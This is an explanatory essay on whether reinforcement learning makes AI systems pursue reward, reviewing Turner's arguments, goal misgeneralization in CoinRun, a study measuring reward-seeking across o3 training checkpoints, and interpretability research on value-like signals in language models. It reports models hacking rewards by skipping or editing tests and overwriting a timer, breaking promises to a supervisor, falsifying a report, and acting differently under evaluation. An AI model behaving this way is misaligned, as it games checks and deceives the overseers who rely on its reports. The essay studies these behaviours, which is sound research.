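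Turner defines a reward optimizer as a system that reliably chooses reward without a completed task over a completed task without reward, whether or not it explicitly represents reward.

Some theorems that seem to contradict him guarantee that certain algorithms will find the policy with the most reward, but they assume that the learner keeps trying every action in every state. The learner gets no update from an action it never takes. People don't try every drug to find out how rewarding it is, and a robot that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

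Turner also claimed that a reward function does not describe how good outcomes are. In potential-based shaping, for example, the added rewards don't mean that the intermediate steps are worth anything. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)*, a reply to Turner, accepts both of his claims as true and important but restates them more narrowly.

### The argument from selection

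Critics replied that training selects policies that score well, regardless of what the network computed at first. Suppose a grader marks 95 of 100 problems correctly and rewards a wrong answer on the other five. A policy that solves every problem scores 95, while a policy that predicts what the grader will reward scores 100. No real grader is perfect, so a policy that pursues reward should usually have some advantage.

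The researcher Ajeya Cotra argued on the website Cold Takes that anyone who expects a powerful model not to exploit its training process is claiming to know a particular way in which gradient descent consistently fails to find the best policy. She would want to see researchers correctly predict such failures many times before she felt reassured.

Turner answered that selecting for something does not necessarily produce a creature that aims at it. Evolution selected for reproductive success, yet people don't organize their lives around it. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that always accompanies reward. On the 95 problems that the grader marks correctly, both policies give the same answers and earn the same rewards, so training on those problems favours neither.

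The other five problems do favour the policy that predicts the grader, but a policy that solves problems and has memorized five exceptions also scores 100. The selection argument is therefore a good reason to expect a policy to depart from the intended task wherever the grader errs, but it doesn't show that the policy will come to pursue reward in general instead. That becomes more likely as the grader's errors become more numerous and varied, because exceptions are then harder to memorize and a general model of the grader is more useful.

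Critics also questioned whether training can only build on computations that already exist. A language model starts with random weights and comes to represent the meanings of words, so they asked why a policy couldn't come to represent reward. Turner replied that learning to predict text supplies an exact target for every word, whereas reinforcement learning depends on which actions the policy happens to take. He added that a policy must distinguish exits from walls to get through a maze, but doesn't need to represent the number that records its reward. This is convincing for a maze, but less so for a model that faces many graders with different standards, because information about the grader would help it choose its actions.

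### People, planners and blueberries

Turner also drew an analogy to people, who learn from reward, though most come to care about friends or dogs rather than the signal in their brains. The analogy is weak because other things shape people too. Critics pointed to the fear of death and the wish for one's children to do well, which are hard to explain by reward learning alone. Evidence that mice have separate value and habit signals also makes a brain a poor stand-in for a network trained by a single policy gradient.

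Whether a trained policy pursues reward also depends on the learning algorithm. Imagine an agent that has always earned a reward of 1 for finding a raspberry and now faces a maze containing a blueberry worth 100. Turner thought a far-sighted agent might stay out of the maze, because the blueberry would train it to seek blueberries and it would end up with fewer raspberries. A critic objected that an agent able to foresee that update could also foresee the reward. EfficientZero, which plans with a learned model of its environment, would go for the blueberry.

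The disagreement is over how the agent ranks its plans. An agent pursues reward if its designers built it to rank plans by predicted reward, but it may not if it ranks them by preferences it has already learned. In 2023 Turner clarified that his argument concerned policy gradient methods without a learned model of the environment. Developers train many language models with such methods, though it is debatable whether a network that can reason about the future lacks such a model.

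### The agent that ran past the coin

Experiments that predate Turner's essay show that a correct reward function can leave a policy's goal undetermined. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and went to the end of the level. Another agent, which had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze during training, went to that corner even when the cheese was somewhere else.

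*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) defines the training-compatible goal set as the reward functions that fit everything an agent does in the states it visits during training. For CoinRun, this set includes both a reward for reaching the coin and a reward for reaching the end of the level. Anyone inferring reward from behaviour faces the same ambiguity.

More varied training can reduce goal misgeneralization. Langosco's group found that the agent ignored the coin less often when more of the training levels had randomly placed coins. When Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins scattered over only the last 20% of each level learned to collect them anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training that aims to minimize the agent's worst shortfall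 from the best possible score, which focuses practice on the levels where a mistaken goal lowers the score most.

Later work suggests a simpler explanation for the original agent's behavior than that it wanted to reach the end of the level. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of test levels. A program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. In one level, the trained agent jumped up and down forever with the coin to its left.

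In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and Nguyen (2024) let a CoinRun agent ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Asking for help improved its performance, but when the decision to ask was based on the agent's internal state, the agent asked only after it had already made mistakes. Further investigation suggested that its internal state did not represent the coin. The agent may therefore have learned responses that moved it to the right rather than a goal in any rich sense.

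These results support Turner's claim that rewarding an outcome need not produce a policy that pursues it. They provide little evidence about whether a more capable network would pursue reward itself. The CoinRun agent had no information about graders or training, so it could not have pursued a grader's approval.

### Reward hacking, reward-seeking and valuing reward

Language models do have this knowledge, and people use "reward hacking" for several things such a model might do.

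| | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | It earns reward in a way its designers did not intend | It marks difficult tests to be skipped |
| Reward-seeking | It adjusts its behaviour to what it believes its grader rewards | It uses double quotation marks because it believes the grader prefers them |
| Valuing the reward signal | It treats a high reward as an end in itself | It makes its reward function return the largest possible number, although this serves no other purpose |

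The definition of reward-seeking comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), which uses "grader" broadly to include the process that scores a model in training, an evaluation that tests it, or a monitor that watches it in use. A shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), stresses that reward hacking and reward-seeking do not imply each other. For example, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle endlessly, crashing into targets for points, instead of finishing the race. It was reward hacking, but it had no concept of a grader. Conversely, a reward-seeking model with a good grader might behave perfectly.

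A reward-seeker may also value the reward signal only as a means to something else. For instance, it might satisfy its grader so that developers have no reason to retrain it.

Some cases are hard to classify. One model, told to minimize a function's running time, overwrote the timer so that it returned zero. This was reward tampering if the timer counts as part of the reward mechanism, but an ordinary reward hack if the timer is just one of the inputs to the reward.

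### Turner's reassessment

By late 2025, language models were hacking their rewards so often that people asked Turner whether he had been wrong. In December he answered that almost all known cases involved unintended solutions, such as writing a test's expected answers into a program, and did not show models pursuing the reward signal for its own sake. He still held that the definition of reward does not make it a policy's goal, that realistic reward functions do not represent goals, and that reinforcement learning will not produce systems whose main aim is the reward signal.

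Turner did withdraw one of his arguments. In 2022 he had reasoned that pursuit of reward could become a system's main goal only if it began early in reinforcement learning, before the system knew what reward was. But language models first learn from text that includes discussions of reward and of AI systems that chase it. They can therefore reason about reward from the first reinforcement-learning update, and training can strengthen that reasoning. Turner now considers direct pursuit of reward more likely than he did then. He also worries that models may have learned a stereotype of clever AI systems as reward-chasers and may act it out.

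Turner supports his remaining prediction with an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead a model in stages toward rewriting its own reward function. By his count, it did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. This is good evidence that the model had no strong tendency to tamper, but a model can pursue reward without tampering, and Turner acknowledges that nobody had experimental data on that. A model's written reasoning doesn't settle whether it pursues reward either. A model that writes "To get higher reward, I should do X" could be speaking loosely about doing well, repeating a phrase it picked up from text, treating reward as a means to another goal, or stating what it values.

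Turner predicts that nobody will publish a convincing example of a system that meets all of these conditions:

- It chooses more reward without a completed task over a completed task without more reward, more than 70% of the time and across varied tasks.
- It came to do this through standard reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximize reward or training on examples of doing so.
- It tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by tampering with the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

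The last condition makes the test stricter than his definition of a reward optimizer, which mentions only the choice. A model that readily gave up tasks for reward but never interfered with the process would fit the definition and fail the test.

### Teaching two copies opposite facts

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research set out to measure reward-seeking without relying on what a model writes about its reasons. When a grader rewards what the developers intended, a model that pursues the grader's approval behaves the same as one that pursues the developers' intentions. The researchers therefore changed what a model believed about the grader and checked whether its behaviour changed to match.

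The researchers trained the model on thousands of invented documents, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers, all written as if the grader had a certain preference. They did not state the preference in the prompt because a capable model may disbelieve such a statement or recognize that it is being tested. The documents described what the grader rewarded but never showed AI models acting on it, so that the model could not simply imitate their behavior.

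Teaching a single fact was not enough, because a model that learns its grader rewards a certain style may conclude that users like the style too, and adopt it to please them. An early version of the experiment had this problem. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read about a fictional European regulation on coding style and reasoned that the leadership must want it to comply.

The final design therefore sets the grader against a rival authority and uses two copies of the model. One copy learns that the grader prefers a style and the rival prefers its opposite. The other copy learns the reverse. Then

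grader gap = rate of the style in the first copy − rate of the style in the second copy

If the first copy uses the style 90% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 60 percentage points in the grader's favour. The gap would be negative for a model that followed the rival and near zero for one that followed neither.

The researchers chose three matters of Python style with no correct answer: two ways of building a list, single or double quotation marks, and two ways of handling errors. The competing authorities were users, OpenAI's leadership and fictional European Union law, which served as a control because a model should have little reason to follow it. Each copy of the model trained on about 9,200 documents, half for each of two authorities.

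### The rise during o3's training

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run for o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. The run used reinforcement learning to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover every pair of authorities, every style and both directions, then tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

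On average, the gap in favour of the grader over each of the three authorities it was compared with grew from the early checkpoint to the late one. The estimated probability of an increase rounded to 1.000 in each case. The gap between two other authorities, such as users and the leadership, changed comparatively little. Training had therefore made the model more responsive to the grader in particular, not just to any authority it had read about.

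The increase was clear on short Python problems, but results were mixed on longer programming exercises. On coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma, the probability that the grader had gained relative to users was only 0.171. Højmark and colleagues don't know why the results varied. The model may seek reward less in some settings, or recall the documents less often.

Recall is also the most serious alternative explanation for the overall increase, because the late checkpoint mentioned the invented facts more often in its reasoning. The researchers repeated the analysis using only answers in which the model recalled a preference correctly and confused none. The gap still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 against each rival. But this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on each of the ten tasks they had added to the original four, so the comparison rests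 on little data. Two other checks are more reassuring, since all four checkpoints recalled the facts about equally well when asked directly, and the increase remained among answers with reasoning of similar length.

A better programmer might also think of graders more readily simply because grading is closer to coding than leadership is. Højmark and colleagues suggest setting the grader against Python's official style guide but haven't yet done so.

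### Honesty that depends on the grader

Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers next tested a conflict between honesty and completing a task. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewarded completing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. Each was then given a coding task that it could complete only with a restricted tool. To gain access to the tool, it had to promise a supervisor never to use it. The table gives the share of about 300 attempts in which the model made the promise and broke it.

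| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified a regulatory report, also produced a small gap at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late checkpoint.

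The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it read any of the documents, so the 87% is not mainly the effect of teaching a model that dishonesty pays. The large change was in the other copy, which mostly kept its promise after learning that the grader rewarded honesty. This suggests that the late checkpoint's usual dishonesty partly reflected an assumption that graders reward finished work. It also means that the second copy's honesty could disappear if its beliefs about the grader changed.

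That second condition comes close to the choice in Turner's test. The copy usually gave up a task that the leadership wanted done in favour of conduct that only the grader rewarded. But the documents also made honesty more prominent overall, which may have contributed to the result, and the two scenarios were much less varied than the range Turner asks for. The model also did not try to influence the reward signal, so the result does not overturn his prediction.

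### Checking the measure

Højmark and colleagues tested whether the gap tracks what a model is trying to satisfy by applying the method to models whose tendencies they already partly knew. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short Python problems, the gaps always favoured the authority that the version was trained to please. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. The original model had also leaned toward the grader, and training had moved it toward users.

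A more demanding check used two models that another organization, Redwood Research, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. The researchers compared how each model and its original version chose between two ways of building a list, averaging over the three rivals.

| Model | Grader gap before training to hack | Grader gap after |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
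| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, and the models also followed the grader's supposed taste in code, so the increase suggests that they had learned something broader than one trick. Redwood had independently formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b picked up reward-seeking faster than Kimi K2.5 and did it more openly, which fits the difference in size.

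This supports the measure but doesn't fully validate it, because reward hacking is not the same as reward-seeking, and nobody had an independent score for reward-seeking. The researchers also had to adjust the documents and the training method extensively before the technique worked reliably, so a small gap in a new model might mean only that training on the documents hadn't worked. The evidence of an increase during ordinary training comes from a single run, tested mostly on short tasks.

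### Approval as an end or as a means

Even with these limits, the o3 results count against any view on which a policy trained by reinforcement learning just carries out the task regardless of how it will be graded. They fit Turner's revised view better than his original one. The model already contained information about graders when this training began, and further training made its behaviour depend on them more.

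We cannot tell from the gap why the model follows the grader. Højmark and colleagues deliberately define reward-seeking to include both models that value approval for itself and those that seek it for another purpose, such as avoiding modification. A model that satisfies graders only to avoid retraining has no reason to continue once it believes retraining is impossible, but a model that values approval for itself should continue.

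The same two-copy method could test this. Both copies would learn the same fact about what the grader prefers, but only one would learn that grades no longer affect the model. If that copy stopped following the grader, the model probably sought approval as a means to something else. If it continued, the model might value approval or might have acquired a habit of complying with graders. Telling these apart would probably require evidence from inside the network as well as from its behaviour.

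## Value and error signals found inside language models

Behaviour alone could not show why o3 followed its grader. Several groups have examined models' internal activity and found signals that resemble values, prediction errors or preferences. The groups used different methods, and their signals measure different things.

### Probes and steering vectors

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. After each layer, the token's state is a long list of numbers, its activations, and one position in the list is a unit. A probe is a small separate model that researchers train to predict some quantity from these numbers. The simplest kind gives each activation a weight and adds up the results:

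prediction = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

If the probe works on new examples, the activations contain information about the quantity, but the model may not use it. For example, if a model fails more often on long problems, a probe could predict success from the length of the question, even if nothing in the model estimates its chance of success.

To test for use, researchers have to change the activations and see what happens. One way is to add a steering vector, which is often the difference between the average activations in two conditions:

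v = average in condition 1 − average in condition 2

h ← h + αv

Here α sets the strength of the push. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, built such a vector for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. They generated 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and receives +1 or −1 for each attempt. Once the player has found the rule, each new paragraph contains a point where it satisfies that rule. The vector is the average activation after that point minus the average before it.

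On competition maths problems, steering toward the "after" side made the model correct itself less often and express more confidence in its answer. Steering the other way made it backtrack more. When the researchers asked whether the answer was incorrect rather than correct, the effect on "yes" reversed, so the vector was not just making that word more likely.

Steering can also mislead, because strong steering may put the model into a state that never occurs naturally. Similarly, very strong stimulation of dopamine neurons produced effects that a burst of normal size did not.

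### Probes for success and for changes in it

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for both a value signal and a temporal-difference (TD) error signal. They had reason to expect value information inside a capable model because an optimal policy's preferences are known to be related to its values.

The researchers set the reward at 1 if the model's finished answer was correct and 0 if it was wrong. The value of an unfinished answer is then the chance that the model will get the problem right. The value probe was a small neural network that took the activations at one layer as its input. The researchers trained the probe with TD errors, but this is not evidence that the language model itself computes them.

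Xu and colleagues then removed the probe's inputs, starting with the ones it weighted least. Its predictions hardly got worse even when under 1% of the units remained. They call these remaining units value neurons. The probe's predictions, made just before the model began its answer, were only moderately accurate. Across four models and two sets of problems, the probe rated a solved problem above an unsolved one 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Question length alone gave 62%, and for one of the four models it was more accurate than the probe on both sets. The 67% figure is also raised by using whichever number of inputs worked best.

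Reinforcement learning does not seem to have created these units. Xu and colleagues compared a base model with a version later trained by reinforcement learning on maths. The overlap they report implies that the two models shared about 44% of their top 1% of units, compared with about 1% expected by chance.

For the error probe, they needed to know how much each paragraph of an answer helped. They stopped the model at the end of each paragraph, let it finish the answer several times, and counted how often it succeeded. With ten attempts each time, the calculation might look like this:

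| Point in the answer | Correct finishes out of 10 | TD error |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first paragraph | 3 | – |
| After paragraph 1 | 3 | 0 |
| After paragraph 2 | 8 | +0.5 |
| After paragraph 3 | 4 | −0.4 |

The second probe learned to predict the last column from the activations. Again, it did about as well with a small share of the units as with all of them, and the researchers call the units in this small share dopamine neurons. In their examples, one such unit peaks when the model reaches a key step and dips when it makes a mistake.

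The average relationship is much weaker than those examples suggest. In one model, the rank correlation between predicted and measured errors averaged 0.28 across layers when the researchers kept only paragraphs with an error larger than 0.3 in either direction, and 0.15 when they lowered the cutoff to 0.1.

The predictions were still useful. When a model wrote four versions of each paragraph and the probe picked one, accuracy averaged 72.3% across three models, compared with 66.1% for a random pick. But an outside program was using the information, so the result doesn't show that the models use it themselves.

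### Zeroing the value units

To test whether a 7-billion-parameter model uses its value units, researchers set the top 1% of those in a single layer to zero while it solved maths problems. The model normally got 75.2% right.

| Layer | Accuracy with value units zeroed | Accuracy with random units zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% |
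| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% |

Factual recall changed little, with accuracy rising from 42.6% to 46.2% on one set of questions and falling from 27.2% to 24.2% on another. But the researchers tested recall only at layer 2, where the damage to maths was smallest. The results don't show whether recall would survive the zeroing at layer 5, which nearly destroyed mathematical ability. A small disturbance also has many chances to cause a mistake in a long solution, while a factual answer may take only a few words.

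Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and name two possible confounds. Probes trained on different sets of answers might select different units. The selected units might also overlap with the few that have unusually large activations, which could affect the model's performance for reasons unrelated to value. Zeroing other components at layer 2 known for their outsized influence lowered scores on the maths problems by at most 9.4 percentage points, which makes the second confound less likely but doesn't rule it out.

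Zeroing is a crude intervention. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that it can push activations outside their normal range, which makes it hard to separate a unit's real function from the effects of the disturbance. An alternative is to replace each activation with the same unit's activation on a different input. The paper's main result held under both methods, so the results from zeroing value units may well hold under replacement too.

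In one of the controls, the researchers trained another probe to predict the model's next token, then zeroed the 1% of units that the probe weighted most heavily. This did no harm, even though the model's only task is to choose the next token. A probe's weights are therefore a poor guide to which units the model depends on.

Even a genuine loss of reasoning ability would not show that the model had been using an estimate of value, since damage to many kinds of information would lower accuracy. The steering results of Jiang and colleagues are more specific evidence, because a model that relies on an estimate of success should persist when the estimate rises and reconsider when it falls.

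### Are they dopamine neurons?

Calling these units "dopamine neurons" implies that they do more than correlate with errors. In animals, artificial bursts of dopamine can reinforce an action or restore learning that blocking would have prevented. Xu and colleagues did not stimulate or silence their error units to see whether the model learned anything. The model's weights stay fixed while it writes an answer, so the units can't train it the way dopamine is thought to train connections in the striatum.

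Zeroing value units in earlier layers changed when one error unit peaked and dipped. But this test zeroed 20% of the units, not 1%, and followed only that error unit. The result suggests that the two kinds of unit are connected, but not that either kind drives learning.

The measurement also differs from a recording of a neuron because, before training the probe, the researchers rescaled each unit's activity by its average over the whole response, including paragraphs the model wrote later. A unit could also peak at key steps because it responded to the wording of a conclusion, without comparing any two estimates.

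Xu and colleagues say the names describe an analogy in computational role and do not establish a biological correspondence. I think "error-predicting units" would be a better name, since the experiments demonstrate only prediction.

### Learning within a prompt

A language model can learn from examples or feedback earlier in the same prompt without any change to its weights. An internal error signal could drive this kind of learning, because what the model has already read affects what it does next.

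In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3 70B a small reinforcement-learning task written as text. The model chose left or right to reach one of two places, then chose again to receive a reward. It played 30 rounds in each of 100 runs, with random choices in the first seven rounds. It often found the best sequence of choices, while an 8-billion-parameter version did no better than chance.

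A learner that used TD errors to estimate action values fitted the model's choices better than one that considered only the immediate reward. A third learner, which just repeated earlier choices, did worse than chance. This resembles the comparison between values and habits in mice.

The researchers looked for the errors themselves using sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. They searched for features that rose and fell with the simulated learner's TD errors. The best one had a correlation of 0.58, so it accounted for about a third of the variation. Its activation changed sharply when the researchers altered the rewards or the layout partway through.

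Setting this feature to zero made the model earn less and behave less like the simulated learner. Zeroing the feature least correlated with TD error did not worsen the fit between the model's choices and the learner. In a second task, the model predicted the moves of a learner crossing a grid. Zeroing four error-like features made its predictions clearly worse, while zeroing control features had little effect.

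A third task had no reward at all. The model read a random walk around a network of 15 named points, arranged in three clusters, and predicted the next point. A TD learner can handle this by predicting how often it will visit each point in the future, with later visits counting for less. If M(s,x) is the prediction for point x from the current point s, then

δ(x) = [1 if s is x, otherwise 0] + γM(s′,x) − M(s,x)

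Each point has its own error, and none of these errors measures whether an outcome is good. The best-matching feature had a correlation of 0.60 with these errors, while the best match for surprise at the next point had a correlation of only 0.18. Zeroing the error feature lowered the model's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%, on a random walk where the highest achievable accuracy was about 25%. So a TD-like signal in a language model need not be a reward prediction error, and may be closer to the general prediction error that some researchers attribute to dopamine.

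In the same task, some decodable information had no obvious use. A probe could identify which points connected one cluster to another, although the model didn't need this information to predict the next step.

Demircan and colleagues come closer than Xu and colleagues to showing that an error signal contributes to learning, because removing it impaired learning. A stronger test would add a positive error after one action and check whether the model then chooses that action more often, as stimulation experiments do with mice. Demircan and colleagues trained new autoencoders for each task, so their features are task-specific, and all their results come from one model.

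### Reward and punishment in an emoji maze

Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, studied how reward affects a model when the rewarded object has no meaning of its own. They trained several language models to move around a maze made of emoji, where a ruler brought reward, a card index brought punishment, and a receipt was neutral. The effects of this training also appeared when they swapped the roles of the emoji, so an existing bias toward the ruler can't explain them.

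After training, the researchers took the average activations for moves onto each kind of tile. They calculated one direction for reward and another for punishment:

- Reward direction = rewarded − average of punished and neutral
- Punishment direction = punished − average of rewarded and neutral

The two directions were nearly opposite. Some of this comes from the method, which would give a cosine of −0.5 between the directions (−1 means exactly opposite) even if the three averages were equally far apart. But the directions were still opposed when the researchers compared each kind of move with neutral moves only, a method that would give +0.5 for equally spaced averages.

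The directions also affected behaviour outside the mazes. Steering with the punishment direction made models describe themselves more negatively, backtrack excessively, refuse harmless requests and express less certainty. Steering with the reward direction had the opposite effects. On maths and general-knowledge questions, activity along the reward direction was higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones, even among answers given with similar confidence.

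Han and colleagues got the same changes in behaviour when they added a direction from a maze-trained model to the activations of a model that had never seen the maze. The effects also appeared in models that had learned only to predict text. The researchers conclude that the direction existed before maze training, and that the training connected the maze to it. They call it a functional welfare axis, meaning an estimate of how well things are going for the system relative to its goals, and make no claim about whether the system has experiences.

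Supervised training, in which a model learns from examples of the right moves, largely reproduced the results. The direction may therefore reflect the difference between getting something right and getting it wrong, which both kinds of training teach. It is not a trace of the reward signal itself if a model can acquire the same link without receiving any reward.

The signal also does not look like a prediction error. A trained model can predict where its move will lead, so an error should have shrunk by the time it gets there, while a value should have grown. A direct test would vary the reward's size and predictability.

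Other researchers have questioned the idea of functional welfare behind the experiment. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) argues that a model shouldn't count as doing badly just because it represents itself as failing, since this doesn't tell us whether it will cheat, give up or become apprehensive. *desiderata for functional welfare experiments on llms* adds that the axis combines the monitoring of success with the reaction to failure. Steering a failing model upward might therefore make it less negative only by stopping it from registering that it is failing.

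### Choices between tasks

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) started from a model's choices instead of rewards. They repeatedly offered the model two tasks and recorded which one it carried out. From these choices they calculated a score for each of 6,000 tasks, then trained a linear probe to predict the scores from the model's activations. They call the probe's weights a preference vector.

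For new tasks, the correlation between the probe's predicted scores and the actual scores was 0.87 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 in Qwen-3.5-122B. The probe could have been relying on the subject of each task, so the researchers trained a second probe on the output of a program that only encodes text. The second probe's predictions were less accurate, especially on subjects missing from its training.

The researchers then told Gemma to adopt other personas, including an evil one whose scores had a slightly negative correlation with those of the normal assistant (−0.15). The probe trained on the assistant still predicted the evil persona's scores, though weakly (+0.24), which a probe that tracked only the assistant's preferences should not have done. The probe also switched from rating harmless responses above harmful ones to the reverse, while the text-only probe did not.

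Steering had a much larger effect. The researchers added the preference vector to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from the tokens of the other. Gemma then chose a given task about 1% or 99% of the time, depending on the steering direction. A random vector of the same size had no effect. Across six prompted personas, the same preference vector moved the average choice rate from about 5% to 95%.

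In Qwen, where the probe predicted choices better, steering had no comparable effect. This is the clearest case here of a quantity that researchers can decode but not control. Qwen may still use the information. It activates different parts of its network for different tokens, so steering at one layer may not work well. The sharing between personas also has limits. When researchers gave Qwen a sadistic persona through training instead of a prompt, the assistant's probe barely predicted that persona's preferences.

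Gilg and colleagues call the vector evaluative, meaning that it represents how favourable a task is to the model in its current context. However, the scores come from the model's choices, and habits or trained refusals can produce the same choices as values. The vector predicts and, in Gemma, controls what the model tends to choose, but this does not show why the model has those tendencies.

### Telling the signals apart

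| Signal | What the researchers matched it to | What changed when they altered it |
|---|---|---|
| Value units (Xu) | Chance of a correct answer | Maths accuracy fell |
| Error units (Xu) | Change in that chance after each paragraph | Not tested |
| TD features (Demircan) | Errors of a simulated learner | Learning and prediction got worse |
| Welfare axis (Han) | Rewarded and punished moves | Tone, confidence, backtracking and refusals |
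| Preference vector (Gilg) | Choices between tasks | Choices, in Gemma but not in Qwen |

When an answer is going steadily well, the success estimate is high but the prediction error is zero. The success estimate also differs from what drives the model's choices. Jiang and colleagues raised the activations of one option in a list along their value axis, and the model did not pick it more often. A similar change along Gilg's vector almost completely determined Gemma's choice. Jiang and colleagues also trained 50 copies of their model to pick one particular word from a list. The preferred word then had the highest value in 36% of trials, up from 21%, so the training affected the success estimate, but the estimate still did not reliably show which word the model had learned to choose.

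The value axis and the welfare axis are harder to separate. Both affect confidence and backtracking, and both are higher for correct work. They may measure much the same thing, although the welfare axis also affects tone and refusals. Testing a model that is playing the evil persona and failing at a harmful task would distinguish either axis from a preference, because the task would suit the persona even though the attempt was going badly.

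None of these experiments shows whose standard of success a model uses. In Xu's maths problems, the correct answer is also the rewarded one. Jiang and colleagues found a hint of a difference in a model that other researchers had trained to recognize evaluations and behave differently during them. After that training, but not before, its activity along the value axis was higher for prompts it had learned to treat as evaluations than for ordinary ones. The model may have associated evaluation with reward, or evaluations may just have given it a clearer idea of what counted as success. To separate these explanations, researchers could use problems that a model knows its grader marks incorrectly, and check whether the signal is higher when the model writes the correct answer or the rewarded one.

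## Where biological reward signals and learned value functions differ

The theory matches dopamine to the temporal-difference (TD) error, and the recordings from monkeys fit neither reward nor value. People who compare brains with trained networks often mistakenly equate dopamine with reward.

Each of the algorithm's other parts needs its own counterpart in the brain, and some of these matches are much better established than others.

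| Part of the algorithm | Proposed counterpart | How secure the match is |
|---|---|---|
| TD error, δ | Phasic dopamine, especially from the ventral tegmental area (VTA) to the nucleus accumbens | The best supported, though retrospective learning explains much of the same evidence |
| Value, V(s) | Activity of accumbens neurons with the D1 receptor | Good for one circuit, but many other regions also carry value |
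| Weight update | Changes in connections from the cortex to the striatum | Good in outline |
| Policy, or actor | Dorsal striatum | Plausible, but its plasticity does not fit simple models |
| Discount factor, γ | Balance of excitation and inhibition between D1 neurons and dopamine neurons | Suggestive, from artificial stimulation |
| State, s | Patterns of activity in the cortex and elsewhere | Weak, because modellers usually choose the states themselves |
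| Reward, r | Signals about food, water and other needs | Weak, because there may be no single signal |

The evidence for the first two rows comes partly from experiments in which Campbell and colleagues replaced natural rewards with light. The light activated dopamine fibres directly, bypassing whatever normally supplies r. The experiments therefore show how the circuit might learn and use a prediction, but not how the brain determines that water is rewarding.

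### Rewards that depend on need

In animals, the reward r depends on the condition of the body as well as on what the animal receives. Water is worth a lot to a thirsty mouse and very little to one that has just drunk its fill, and salty water may become attractive to an animal that is short of salt. A network's training reward comes from a program or grader, which usually applies the same standard regardless of the network's internal state.

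A learner that stores one value per state adapts slowly when its needs change. Suppose a rat learns while hungry and thirsty that food is in the left arm of a maze and water is in the right. Once it has drunk enough, the right arm should lose its value immediately. An ordinary TD learner would have to go there and receive less reward than predicted, probably several times, to learn this.

Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, propose that the brain learns a separate value for each type of reward and weights them by current need:

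V(s) = m_food × V_food(s) + m_water × V_water(s)

When thirst disappears, m_water falls to zero and the right arm loses its value without any new learning. The model predicts that individual dopamine neurons will signal errors about some types of reward more than others.

Mahajan and Seymour (2025) point out in *Composing the value signal for dopamine-mediated learning* that adding separate values can go wrong when a choice has several steps. Suppose the rat is equally hungry and thirsty, so both weights are 0.5. On the left it can take ten units of food or ten of water, but not both. On the right it gets six of each.

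| | Best food value | Best water value | Weighted sum | What the rat can actually get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Right | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The weighted sum favours the left because it combines two plans that the rat can't carry out together. Learning each value under the rat's actual policy avoids this mistake but creates another. While the rat pursues water, its route no longer leads to food, so the food values along that route fall even though the food is still there.

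Mahajan and Seymour's solution is to subtract a penalty for departing from a default policy, the same kind of Kullback–Leibler penalty that developers use for language models. In their simulations, the penalty kept the separate values stable as priorities changed and allowed the learner to combine them correctly. It also behaves like an action prediction error, which would mean that the habit signal in the tail of the striatum contributes to value learning. So far the evidence for this proposal comes from simulations and its fit with earlier experiments.

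In principle, an artificial learner's rewards can depend on its needs, as an animal's do. A programmer could include a robot's battery level in its state and make recharging more rewarding when the battery is low. The practical difference is that a network trained on one combined reward may not represent the components separately, so a change in priorities can require new instructions or more training.

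### One reward, many predictions

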